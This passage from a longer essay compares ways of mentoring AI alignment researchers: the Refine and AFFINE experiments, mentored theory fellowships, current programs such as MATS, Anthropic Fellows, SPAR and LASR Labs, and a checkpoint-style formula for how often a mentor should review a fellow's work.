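Conjecture tried to avoid the problem by not using specialist mentors. From August to October 2022 it ran Refine, a program that paid five people to develop alignment agendas radically different from existing ones. Its director mentored them as a generalist, and was supposed to see the value and flaws in almost any approach without pulling people toward a particular one.

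The participants spent two weeks on reading and debate, mostly about the history and philosophy of science and how to tell whether an alignment idea is good. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas and discussed them with the director. Each discussion covered the assumptions behind an idea, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If there was a clear way to improve the idea, the participant pursued the questions the discussion had raised. Otherwise they stopped working on it, wrote something about it and started on another.

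In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the program's director reported that none of the five participants met his target. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still building an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

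He blamed recruitment first. He had advertised mainly on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat servers, so the applicants were alike in many ways and were unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas, change their minds and cope with the strain of independent research.

The program had taught too little about the alignment problem early on. The director wished he had started with explicit exercises, a tour of existing work, and a lot of practice at finding holes in models of the problem. He thought the participants eventually came to understand the problem deeply, but until then he had to spend much of his effort translating their ideas into something relevant to alignment.

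Besides working through their ideas, he and the participants mostly discussed two concepts he had been developing himself. So even without the specialists, all five people still got a mentor's framework, and now it was the same one.

The participants still published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and all five said they would highly recommend the program. In a later online discussion, one commenter thought it was harsh to count only genuinely new directions. The commenter argued that even a program that did everything right would rarely produce one, and would usually succeed by producing a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, at least two of the five had succeeded. The same commenter agreed that three months was clearly too short. Another suggested asking established researchers whether the participants seemed well on the way to new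 directions, which is a more sensible test after three months.

Refine's five participants are also too few to show that people need specialist mentors to do original work. If one participant in ten succeeds on average, a group of five will have no successes 59% of the time. Even with a 45% success rate, a group that size would have no successes about 5% of the time. Refine's most useful lesson is probably that feedback on a new idea helps more once the person understands the problem the idea is meant to solve.

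The director ended the program after one cohort. He had come to doubt its goal of training people to find new directions, because this left the hardest questions for them to answer, and he preferred to work on those questions directly.

### AFFINE

AFFINE dropped new research as a goal altogether. Its first seminar brought thirty people to the Czech countryside from April 28 to May 28, 2026. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* asked participants to spend the month learning large pieces of the problem and teaching them to each other. Two mentors were to be there full time, and others would visit or join remotely. According to AFFINE, talks and workshops were planned for four days a week, and participants ran their own sessions on two more.

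The seminar depended on peer teaching. People used an app to list topics they were willing to explain, and others booked conversations with them. Explaining an idea often exposes gaps in the explainer's understanding, and thirty people can have fifteen such conversations at once without a mentor present. However, two newcomers may share a misunderstanding, as may fellows who work in pairs.

The organizers argued against giving each person a single mentor because there aren't enough really good mentors and because working under one discourages the independence people need to set new directions. The first reason is plainly true of alignment. The second is plausible, but the organizers had no mentored group to compare with. They also had their own framework. They believed most of the field was neglecting the central problem, and they told participants which kind of work to look toward.

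On average, participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later, the average participant was still in touch with about seven others.

The ratings don't show whether anyone understood the problem better or went on to do better research. The organizers would have preferred to measure how freely people had come to think, but they admit they can't. They could measure something close to it by asking participants to critique the same alignment proposal on the first and last days, then having outside researchers grade the critiques without knowing which came first.

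The organizers also found it surprisingly hard to persuade participants that nobody would judge their output. Participants kept trying to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organizers called a meeting and told everyone to stop concentrating on visible results. The participants had some reason for suspicion, since the announcement had said about ten of them might get a year-long fellowship afterward. The organizers planned to choose fellows partly for how well they helped others, but people who want a fellowship will still try to look impressive.

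AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027. The organizers plan to introduce the hard problems earlier, run fewer activities and add workshops on methods for criticizing ideas. They also want each fellow to have a particular mentor for open-ended guidance. This partly reverses their case against single mentors, though a mentor who answers questions has much less influence over a fellow than one who owns the project.

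### Theory fellowships with mentors

The theory streams at MATS keep the traditional weekly one-on-one meeting but often give fellows more time. For summer 2026, Abram Demski, who leads the justified trust in AI stream, planned by default to meet each fellow alone for an hour a week and to hold a two-hour weekly group meeting that might include outside collaborators. At the Alignment Research Center, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not uncommon. Several empirical streams in the same listings offer a single hour.

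The extra time makes sense because conceptual researchers have to rely on conversation for some of what experiments provide in other research. A group meeting is also an efficient way to provide that time. With three fellows, Demski's schedule would take five hours of his week and give each fellow three contact hours. More importantly, each fellow would hear other people disagree with Demski, particularly if the outside collaborators came.

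Demski tells applicants that their fit with his stream is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. Someone who is excellent at mathematics but has no philosophical skill could prove theorems but might struggle to see which ones are worth proving. A mentor can use the same distinction to decide what a fellow needs. A fellow who is stronger in mathematics should spend meetings defending their choice of assumptions, while one who is stronger in philosophy may need a collaborator who can check proofs.

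The Alignment Research Center has a narrower agenda, to explain mathematically how neural networks behave. Its fellows work in its offices, so they will probably learn its framework thoroughly and hear less about competing ones. MATS has not published separate results for its theory streams, so nobody can say whether fellows in those streams do better than Refine's did.

The 2022 PIBBSS fellowship offers some results on mentored conceptual research. Twenty fellows from fields such as philosophy, neuroscience and physics spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, then 12 weeks working with 14 alignment mentors. PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. Both assessments come from people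 involved in the fellowship, who may be biased towards it, but they are still useful evidence because the fellows produced work that could be judged and the mentors had other uses for their time.

The organizers' main regret was that fellows wrote up too little of their progress. Many fellows aimed to write academic articles, which take longer than forum posts, so other researchers couldn't criticize their ideas until much later. Fellows with little research experience also struggled and would have benefited from more structure.

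PIBBSS wanted more output, while AFFINE had to tell people to stop producing it. These positions are easier to reconcile if writing is separated from publishing. Having to publish something by week 12 gives fellows a reason to choose a safe topic, whereas writing a page every week for three readers gets them criticism early without that pressure.

PIBBSS also considered running part of its program without mentors, using peers, program staff and junior AI researchers instead. Someone would still have to give informed criticism, which is hard to delegate. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a five-week theory program whose organizer promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, expecting technically stronger teammates to help. Giving useful feedback turned out to require an understanding of alignment research, good communication and several free hours a day,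 and only the organizer had all three. Of the 298 people who signed up, about 15 took part. The late start and disorganization explain much of that, so the failure is weak evidence about teaching theory. Still, anyone planning a program without mentors should first count the people who can give good feedback.

### Time to fail

AFFINE hopes to follow its seminar with a year-long fellowship, and wouldn't expect promising new results even then. The best evidence supporting this kind of patience comes from Azoulay and colleagues.

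The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, typically appoints biologists for five years, lets them change direction freely and usually renews them at least once. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically last three years, pay for a specific project and are harder to renew after a failure. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. They gave more weight to prize winners who had resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments.

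By the study's preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This suggests that they were taking bigger risks, because merely picking better scientists wouldn't be expected to produce more failures. But HHMI may have picked people who were about to take risks anyway. HHMI also gave them a lot of money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding.

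The gains took four or five years to appear. For the first three years, the two groups published at about the same rate. Anyone who had judged the HHMI scientists after 12 weeks, or even after two years, would have concluded that the money made no difference.

These were established scientists, though. Most were close to getting tenure, and HHMI looked for people who had already published important work without their mentors. Beginners may not respond the same way. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, and randomly varied its size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on untenured ones. Overall, a realistic change in a grant's design shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. A fellow who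 needs a job in six months is in a weaker position than an untenured professor, so a longer project may not make them bolder.

HHMI's scientists also had reason to believe that it would tolerate early failure. About 15% of them lost their appointment at the first review, and how much they had achieved made no detectable difference to who did. At the second review 28% lost theirs, and achievement did affect the outcome. AFFINE's participants were asked to believe a similar promise within a month, while some of them were hoping for a place in the next program.

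A mentor can't offer five years of security, but can make failure less damaging for the fellow. In the first week, the mentor can promise to describe in the reference how well the fellow reasons, including how they handled ideas that failed. A page on why a promising definition doesn't work should count as a good outcome, and the mentor should show the fellow an example from an earlier project.

A supervisor can be patient about results and still review the work often. HHMI scientists presented their work to each other every year and defended it before a panel of eminent outsiders at each review. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, a blog post on research funding, argues that a series of shorter grants could achieve the same as a long one, because even a theorist can show intermediate results and failed approaches along the way. That seems right about reviewing the work. But if each review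 can end the funding, people will prepare for the review, so it's better to criticize the work often and decide only occasionally whether it continues.

### Feedback on an untestable idea

Feedback such as "interesting" or "I'm not convinced" doesn't help a fellow decide what to do next. Suppose a fellow brings this definition to a meeting: a system is honest if it gives the same answer no matter who is asking or what they want to hear.

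The mentor should first restate the claim and ask whether the restatement is right. For example, the mentor might ask, "So a system that never adjusts its answer to please people is honest, and any system that does adjust it is dishonest?" The fellow may agree, or may realize that they only meant the second half. Either way, the claim under discussion is now clear. Many objections to vague ideas are to something the fellow never meant.

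Next they look for counterexamples. A system that tells everyone the same lie satisfies the definition, so consistency isn't enough for honesty. A system that explains tides differently to a physicist and a six-year-old fails it, although neither explanation need be dishonest. An obvious fix for the second problem is to require only that the answers don't contradict each other. The first problem has no obvious fix, so the fellow can't use consistency to define honesty, but the revised requirement may still be a condition that honest systems must meet.

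Some alignment researchers play a game called builder-breaker, in which one person proposes a solution and another describes a specific situation where it would fail. It works best if they swap roles, because a fellow who only builds may come to treat criticism as the mentor's job. The mentor should also let the fellow break one of the mentor's ideas, preferably one the mentor still believes in.

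Finally, the fellow and the mentor each say what would change their mind. The fellow might give up the condition if an honest system sometimes had to contradict itself. The mentor might take the condition more seriously if it allowed the theory of debate to drop an assumption. These answers give the fellow two tasks for the week. If the mentor can't think of anything, the objection is a matter of taste or comes from the mentor's framework. It may still be correct, but the fellow has more reason to ask someone else.

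Splitting the idea up reduces how much depends on the mentor's opinion.

| What the fellow claims | How to check it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem follows from the definition | Go through the proof | A mathematician, or increasingly an AI model |
| The definition gets clear cases right | Look for counterexamples | Other fellows and the mentor |
| Current AI systems meet the condition | Put the same question to a model as several different users | Anyone who can run the experiment |
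| The result would help make AI safe | Argue about it, and see whether anyone can build on it | The mentor, and researchers who disagree with the mentor |

The last claim matters most, and the mentor shouldn't be its only judge. Around weeks four and nine of a 12-week project, the fellow can send a two-page summary to two outside researchers, at least one of whom works in a different framework. The researchers should reply separately, before they or the fellow hear the mentor's view. If both find the same flaw, it is probably real. If only the researcher from the different framework objects, the fellow has found an assumption they share with the mentor, and can ask what would happen to the idea without it.

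Fellows can also protect their own view of the problem by writing it down before they read the mentor's work. Two days at the start of the program are enough. What they write will usually be naive, but the mentor can point out the parts worth keeping. The fellow can reread it in week six to see which of their questions they have answered and whether they dropped any without answering them.

A reasonable schedule is an hour alone with the mentor each week and a longer group discussion, with the fellow submitting a written page the day before. The mentor should answer factual questions quickly but needn't comment on half-formed ideas every day, since the route-finding experiment suggests that people explore more when they spend some time apart. No study has tested this schedule on conceptual research.

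The mentor and fellow also need a rule for when to drop an idea, because a conceptual idea rarely fails outright and a fellow can keep repairing one for months. They could agree to drop an idea when three repairs have failed against the same counterexample, or when two weeks of work haven't made the claim clearer or more useful. As in Refine, the fellow then writes a page about the idea so that another researcher can look for a repair that the fellow and mentor missed.

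## Comparing the current programs

The program decides some of these matters before the mentor and fellow meet, including how many weeks they have, whether they work in the same building, and sometimes who picks the research question. Nine programs that ran or recruited in 2026 describe their terms in enough detail to compare.

Two of the nine programs belong to AI companies. Anthropic has run the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship in April. Three are in England. LASR Labs puts fellows in teams that each write a paper, ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge (*Frequently Asked Questions*), and Pivotal runs one in London (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*). Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, runs Astra, and *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*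 describes the program's machine learning side. The others are MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, where people join online teams to work on a project leader's idea. Researchers from UK AISI mentor in at least five of the nine. Mathematicians can also apply to Iliad's 14-week fellowship in applied math for alignment (Iliad, 2026).

| Program | Length | Full or part time | Place | Fellows per mentor | Promised contact | Who chooses the project | Other support | Extension |
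|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | Full time, rare exceptions | Berkeley or London; some remote | About 1.2 (120 fellows, 100 mentors) | At least 1 hour a week | Varies by stream | Research manager, stipend, compute, housing | 6–12 months, by application |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Full time | Berkeley, London or remote | Not stated | Not stated | Mentors pitch; fellow chooses and shapes | Stipend, compute | Possible |
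| SPAR | 3 months | Part time, 5–20 hours a week | Remote | Mentor decides | 2–10 mentor hours a week for the whole project | Mentor proposes; mentees apply | Required written reports, project grants | Optional |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Full time | London | A team of 3–4 | Not stated | Fellows rank projects after a week of study | Stipend, workshops, career coaching | Not stated |
| Astra, empirical stream | About 5 months | Full time | Berkeley; some in London | Not stated | One meeting a week, length not stated | Host organization pitches; fellow and mentor decide | Research manager, stipend, compute, job placement | Not stated |
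| ERA | 10 weeks | Full time | Cambridge, England | Not stated | A one-hour call each week | Fellow, with ERA's help | Research manager, stipend, compute | Short, in select cases |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Not stated | London | Not stated | One individual meeting a week, length not stated | Not stated; applicants apply to particular mentors | Research manager, stipend, compute | Up to 6 months |
| AI Safety Camp | About 14 weeks | Part time, 10 hours a week | Online | Usually 2–4 per project lead | One team meeting a week, length not stated | Project lead | Feedback on the plan; no stipends | Teams may carry on |
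| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 5 months | Not stated | Berkeley or remote | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stipend, compute | Not stated |
| PhD | Usually 3–6 years | Either | University | Varies | Varies | Varies by field and supervisor | Courses, other academics, fellow students | Depends on funding |

### What an hour a week means

MATS and ERA are the only programs that promise each fellow a set amount of a mentor's time, about an hour a week in both cases. By comparison, half of the PhD students in the *Nature* survey got less than an hour a week alone with their supervisor. The hour can take very different forms, even within the empirical streams at MATS.

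In the summer 2026 MATS listings, the AI control mentor uses the one-hour meeting to go through the fellow's research log, while the cybersecurity mentors use theirs for high-level guidance. Arthur Conmy's scheduled hour is a group meeting, so three fellows would each get about 20 minutes on their own work, though he also helps with obstacles between meetings. Neel Nanda meets with a pair of fellows for 90 minutes. The largest stream promises weekly meetings with project mentors, but its listing doesn't give their length.

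Conmy's stream ranks near the bottom in scheduled hours, but this probably understates how closely he supervises. He tells applicants that he enjoys being closely involved in projects and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast. His stream should therefore suit a quick programmer who doesn't yet have much research taste, though someone with good judgment who codes slowly might learn more elsewhere.

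Fellows may get more than the minimum. In winter 2023–24, the median at MATS was 2.0 mentor hours a week. That program had 63 fellows and a little over 20 mentors, or nearly three fellows per mentor. The summer 2026 program had almost as many mentors as fellows, so mentors could have more time for each person now. But many mentors share projects, which makes the ratio a poor guide to anyone's workload, and a median from three years ago doesn't guarantee the same hours today.

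SPAR's seemingly more generous hours can still leave little time for each mentee. According to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*, mentors commit 2 to 10 hours a week and can accept as many mentees as they like. A mentor with two hours and four mentees could hold a one-hour team meeting and then have 15 minutes for each person.

### A short program with an extension

The main MATS program is shorter than Anthropic's four-month program, lasting 12 weeks in the summer and 10 in the autumn. But MATS says that about 75% of its fellows continue into an extension. If every extension lasted six months, the minimum, fellows would spend an average of 4.5 months in extensions and less than three in the main program. This fits MATS's estimate that extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS.

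A mentor can therefore take on a question that won't fit into 12 weeks, but can't be sure the fellow will be there to finish it. If the 75% and MATS's 80% acceptance rate for extensions cover the same cohorts, nearly all fellows apply for one and MATS turns down about one in five.

The decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and on a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones, which have traditionally been a research plan and a poster. By week 12, even a fellow with a nine-month project needs something a stranger can assess. The mentor and fellow should decide together early what that will be. If the project is a detector of shutdown resistance, it could be a dataset with reliable labels and one simple baseline, even if the detector doesn't work yet.

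The extension matters because ten weeks is often too short to finish a paper. Fellows in the 2024 extension told MATS that they had only just built momentum when the main program ended and were far from publishable results. Even with four more months, they were evenly split between falling short of their original goals, meeting them and exceeding them.

Fellows saw less of their mentors during that extension, and MATS now expects them to work with high autonomy by that stage. But this change comes at a set date, whether or not the fellow is ready. Before agreeing to meet less often, a mentor should check that they would endorse most of the decisions the fellow has recently made alone.

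Extensions also increase mentors' workload. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. If a mentor takes two fellows from each and three quarters of them stay for another six months, the mentor will be supervising an average of about 1.2 fellows in the main program and 2.25 in extensions. A mentor who plans only for the two new fellows will greatly underestimate the work.

### Four months inside one company

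According to Anthropic, its program began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It is now much larger and lasts four months, which gives fellows about five weeks more than the MATS summer program to get from a question to a paper. An extension is possible, but fellows can't plan on one.

All the projects serve Anthropic's research priorities, which makes some parts of supervision easier. The mentor probably wants the answer for their own work, and other people at the company may know the same methods. A good result can also be useful immediately. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of attacks on a model's safeguards after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic says the method became a key part of its deployed safeguards.

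A fellow who doubts those priorities, however, has few alternatives within the program. They also have a reason to keep quiet, because the mentor's employer may soon offer them a job. A mentor can help by inviting criticism of the project in the first week, before the fellow has anything to lose by criticizing it.

Fellows also have less access than employees. Anthropic says its fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces. OpenAI's fellows don't have access to internal systems. A mentor may therefore know from confidential work that an approach fails but be unable to explain why. A fellow who follows the mentor's advice saves time but doesn't learn how to make the same judgment. The mentor should at least say that there is a reason they can't share, so the fellow doesn't mistake the advice for a hunch.

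Anthropic's program and MATS overlap more than their descriptions suggest, since Anthropic researchers also mentor at MATS. Astra falls between the two because its fellows work on a host organization's projects, but it has several hosts. Astra has also moved toward a single long program. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists three months of research and a three-month extension for the cohort that started in January 2026, and about five months for the September cohort.

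### Part-time work from home

A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480 hours. SPAR asks for 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, or 65 to 260 hours in total. AI Safety Camp's ten hours a week add up to 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work.

SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* reports that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. Perez, however, estimates that a beginner working 20 hours a week achieves close to nothing, which would make both programs look pointless. These claims could both be true, because SPAR counts projects and Perez was talking about individuals. According to an earlier version of its website, a SPAR team can put up to 100 hours a week into a project. Five people can finish a paper at that rate if the mentor has already defined the problem and divided it up, though each of them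 may learn only one part of the process.

Part-time programs suit specified projects better than open-ended ones, because someone who has to remember six competing explanations for a model's behavior will lose track of some of them between one Saturday and the next.

A fellow working ten hours a week does about a quarter as much as a full-time fellow, so there is less to discuss and a meeting of 20 or 30 minutes may be enough. It's still worth meeting every week, because a fellow working alone at home has few other people to ask. The written reports that SPAR requires also help if the mentor reads them.

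Fellows in an in-person program may still work apart from their mentors. ERA's fellows share an office in Cambridge but talk to an outside mentor on a weekly call, and Anthropic's mentors visit the shared workspaces where fellows are based. The reliable benefit of working in person is quick help from other fellows nearby. A remote team can get some of this by working together on an open call twice a week.

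Mentors in part-time programs may be fairly new researchers. SPAR looks for mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. AI Safety Camp accepts project leads who are a year into a PhD or have completed a program such as MATS. Mentoring in these programs is a good way for a recent fellow to learn to supervise, and someone who has just learned a method can be good at teaching it. But the project may have nobody more experienced to notice when the mentor is wrong.

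AI Safety Camp partly compensates by reviewing each plan before the lead recruits a team. Every prospective lead who applies on time gets at least one call with an organizer, and earlier project leads may also comment on the plan. Leads must spend at least ten hours a week on the camp, so they are more like senior teammates than distant mentors. Applicants still need to read the project descriptions carefully, because the 27 public projects in the 11th edition included a YouTube channel and a campaign to bring critics of AI together, which would give someone very little practice in alignment research. The camp has since been raising money for a 12th edition on the funding site Manifund.

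### Doing a PhD instead

A doctoral student may spend less time with their supervisor in a typical week than a fellow spends with a mentor, but the relationship lasts much longer. An hour a week at MATS comes to 12 hours over the summer program, while half an hour a week for 45 weeks a year comes to 90 hours over a four-year PhD. In that time the supervisor sees the student choose several problems and abandon some of them, which a fellowship mentor rarely sees.

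Because a PhD is longer, a student can spend six months on a definition that turns out to be useless and still finish, whereas that would use up a whole fellowship and most of an extension. This makes a PhD particularly suitable for conceptual research, as long as the supervisor can tell whether a failed attempt is promising or hopeless.

Finding a suitable supervisor may be the hard part. Many professors who are good at machine learning or mathematics have never worked on alignment, and a student whose supervisor doesn't see why a problem matters may drift toward one the supervisor recognizes. Changing supervisors after two years also sets a student back much more than a bad summer does. An empirical topic can also go out of date. If a thesis proposal is about a flaw in the models of 2026, no model may have that flaw by 2029, so the student needs a question that will still matter after the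 current systems are replaced.

People can do more than one program. About five months after the 2024 MATS extension, four of the 18 fellows MATS followed up with were pursuing a PhD. Doing a fellowship first lets someone find out whether they like research before committing years to a PhD, and gives them a mentor who can write a reference and perhaps stay on as an outside adviser. A doctoral student who can't take a leave of absence could join SPAR for a few hours a week to get advice from someone in alignment.

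### Publications and jobs

Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its program and that over 65% of them have published work from it. In an earlier advertisement, for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of previous fellows had produced papers.

The figure may be lower because the program became less selective as it grew, or because the mentors became busier. But the whole difference could also come from recent fellows who haven't finished writing. Suppose 80% of fellows eventually publish, but a quarter of all fellows left so recently that only 20% of that group have published so far. The overall share would then be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. The two statements also describe slightly different things, because someone can produce a paper without publishing it.

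The job figures have the same problem. The advertisement says that over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time offer from Anthropic, and the newer page says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined. Some people turn down offers, so the lower figure may not be a decline.

MATS had supported over 500 researchers by January 2026 and says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. That would be about 400 people if the rate applied to all 500. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that technical AI safety employed the equivalent of only about 600 people in total. MATS also trains people in governance and security, so both figures could be right, but it evidently defines the field broadly. LASR Labs reports 90% for its alumni, and Constellation reports over 80% for Astra's first cohort, but neither gives the number of people.

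The counts MATS has published leave a lot of room for doubt. It followed up 18 of the 36 people in the 2024 extension and found that 11 of them (61%) were working full time on AI safety and three had no job. The share for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 31% to 81%, depending on how many of the other 18 were also working full time in the field. MATS also reports that around 75% of fellows in that extension published in some form, but it gives the figure for peer-reviewed papers, 57%, once as a share of those who published and once as a share of the whole cohort. If the first description is right, only 43% of the cohort had a peer-reviewed paper.

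Satisfaction ratings are even less useful for comparing designs. Pivotal's fellows gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it. AFFINE's first seminar, which didn't assign mentors or ask for research output, also got 9.1. The latest program MATS reports on got 9.4 from its fellows. People evidently enjoy spending a month or more with others who share their interests, whatever the supervision is like. Häberli and colleagues take Pivotal's own scores "seriously but not too seriously", because they are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

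Selection is a bigger problem than any of these. Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants, and someone who passes its work task and two interviews might well have found a job in the field without the program. LASR Labs recommends its program to people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so many of its participants would be expected to do so. Programs also recruit each other's alumni. Pivotal lists the Anthropic fellowship among the places its fellows have gone, so if a Pivotal alum publishes a paper during that fellowship and then joins Anthropic, both programs can claim the success.

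A program could learn more about its own effect by following up the applicants it almost accepted. If they published nearly as much after two years as the people it accepted, the program was mostly selecting people who would have done well anyway. But even a big difference wouldn't show which part of the program helped, because a MATS fellow gets a mentor, a research manager, funding, computing power and over a hundred peers. Nobody has varied the supervision while keeping the rest the same.

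### Which program suits whom

In the absence of such evidence, applicants can reasonably start with what they are missing.

Someone who isn't sure they want to do research should probably try SPAR first. It doesn't require research experience, and they can keep their job or stay in school. If they find after a month that they dislike the work, they will have lost only a few weekends. The main thing to look for is a project with a clear first task and a mentor who promises an individual conversation at least every two weeks.

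A good engineer who has no research question would fit well at LASR Labs, Astra or Anthropic, where other people bring the projects. LASR Labs offers the most help with finishing a paper, since three or four people spend 12 weeks on one. That is 36 to 48 person-weeks, about as much as one MATS fellow could do in the summer program and a six- to eight-month extension. However, the engineer will learn less about working alone, and an employer may wonder who had the ideas, which is easier to show with an individual project at Anthropic or Astra.

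People who arrive with their own research question have fewer options. ERA builds the mentorship around the fellow's research directions, and its research managers pick the mentor after admission. This helps newcomers who don't know whom to ask, but it means accepting a place without knowing who the mentor will be. Since 2025, Pivotal has instead had applicants apply to particular mentors, a change it made so that projects would be well scoped from the start (Pivotal, 2025). Pivotal better suits applicants with strong views about the mentor, while ERA or a MATS stream that welcomes fellows' ideas better suits those with strong views about the question.

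For an open empirical project, the best choice is probably a program with a likely extension. MATS offers the longest extension. Pivotal offers up to six months, and it accepted about 90% of extension applications in its last reported cohort. An extension matters most at Pivotal because the nine-week program leaves very little time to recover from a failed experiment. A fellow who has to return to a job in week ten should choose a narrower question or a longer program.

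Experienced researchers from other fields usually need an introduction to alignment more than training in research. A MATS stream with an expert mentor could provide such an introduction, and so could a few months at Astra, where over 300 people from the field visit each week. Someone with a permanent post may get nearly as much from leading an AI Safety Camp team and meeting with an alignment researcher for an hour a month.

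Work eligibility and pay may decide an applicant's choice before any of these differences do. Anthropic's fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, whereas MATS, Astra, LASR Labs and ERA help with visas. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for its mid-2026 cohorts, Astra pays $8,400 a month, and MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, plus housing and meals. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for its 13 weeks. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends, so some people can only afford to do it alongside a job.

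SPAR suits a mentor with a defined project and a few spare hours, because mentors choose their own mentees and can decline every applicant. A full-time fellow will usually get further on an open question but also produce more results to read and more decisions to discuss. A mentor with only an hour a week should take one full-time fellow rather than a part-time team of five, unless somebody else can run the team.

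Supervision varies so much between mentors in the same program that a mentor's previous fellows are the best people to ask about it. They can say how many hours they actually got, how many of those were one-to-one, and how long they usually waited for an answer to a question. Applicants to MATS or Pivotal can also ask how often the mentor met fellows during the extension.

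## Working out a timetable

In any of these programs, the mentor and fellow still have to choose how often to review the work. A mentor can estimate a starting interval by guessing how often the fellow takes a wrong turn and how many hours each review takes. Nobody has measured either for alignment fellows, so the numbers below are invented. They illustrate the trade-off between catching mistakes early and spending less time on reviews, and aren't evidence for any schedule.

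### A formula from computing

Computer operators used to face a similar choice. A long program could crash and lose everything since its last save, but saving also took time. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, complained that people chose the interval by rules of thumb with little justification. He showed that a program loses the least time if it saves about every √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). The computers he knew failed every 14.72 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save, so they should have saved about every 21 minutes. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, note that people have used the formula for fifty years.

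A review protects a fellow's work in much the same way. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, and a wrong turn spoils the work done from then until the next review. On average, each wastes half an interval's work.

Scheduling machine inspections is an even closer problem. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, studied machines whose faults only inspection reveals, and allowed for inspectors who sometimes miss a fault. For faults that arise at a constant rate, their result has the same form as the one below, apart from the loss from wrongly stopping good work.

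### The calculation

Suppose the mentor reviews the work every *T* working hours. A review takes *c* hours, counting preparation and both people's time in the meeting. The researcher makes *r* wrong turns per working hour on average, and the mentor catches each one at a review with probability *p*.

A wrong turn is equally likely at any point between reviews, so the next review comes *T*/2 hours later on average. Each time a review misses it, the fellow wastes another *T* hours. Reviews miss it 1/*p* − 1 times on average before one catches it, so the fellow wastes *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1), or *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), hours on average.

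The mentor can also make the opposite mistake. Let *f* be the probability that a review wrongly stops good work, and *L* the hours the fellow then loses. Each review really costs *c* + *fL* hours, and the total loss per working hour is

(*c* + *fL*)/*T* + *rT*(1/*p* − 1/2)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives the best interval:

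*T* = √((*c* + *fL*) / (*r*(1/*p* − 1/2)))

If the mentor catches every mistake and never stops good work, this is Young's formula. At the best interval, the time lost to wrong turns equals the time lost to reviews, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out for computers. A mentor can therefore tell without algebra that reviews are too far apart if a fellow loses much more time to wrong turns than to reviews.

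The formula ignores the chance of a second wrong turn before anybody has caught the first, so it assumes that wrong turns are rare within one interval. According to *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016), a refined version of Young's formula is an excellent estimate while the interval and the save together take less than half the average time between failures. The same limit is a reasonable rough test for supervision.

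### A novice and an experienced fellow

Suppose a review takes three hours of people's time in total: one for the fellow to prepare and one for each of the two people in the meeting. A novice who goes wrong every 40 working hours on average then needs a review about every 15 hours, or two to three times a week. An experienced fellow who goes wrong every 160 hours needs one about every 31 hours, or roughly weekly. The novice only just passes the test for rare wrong turns, since the interval and the review together take up 46% of the average time between wrong turns.

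Even at the best interval, the novice loses about 23 minutes for every hour of work, and the experienced fellow about 12. Meeting once a week instead makes almost no difference to the experienced fellow, but meeting once a fortnight raises their loss to about 17 minutes per hour, or an extra three and a half hours a week.

The guesses can be rough. If the mentor misjudges the rate of wrong turns by a factor of two, the loss rises by only 6%, and an error of a factor of four raises it by 25%. Kaio and Osaki compared several simple inspection schedules with the best one and found that the simple ones cost at most half a percent more. They recommend using whichever is easiest.

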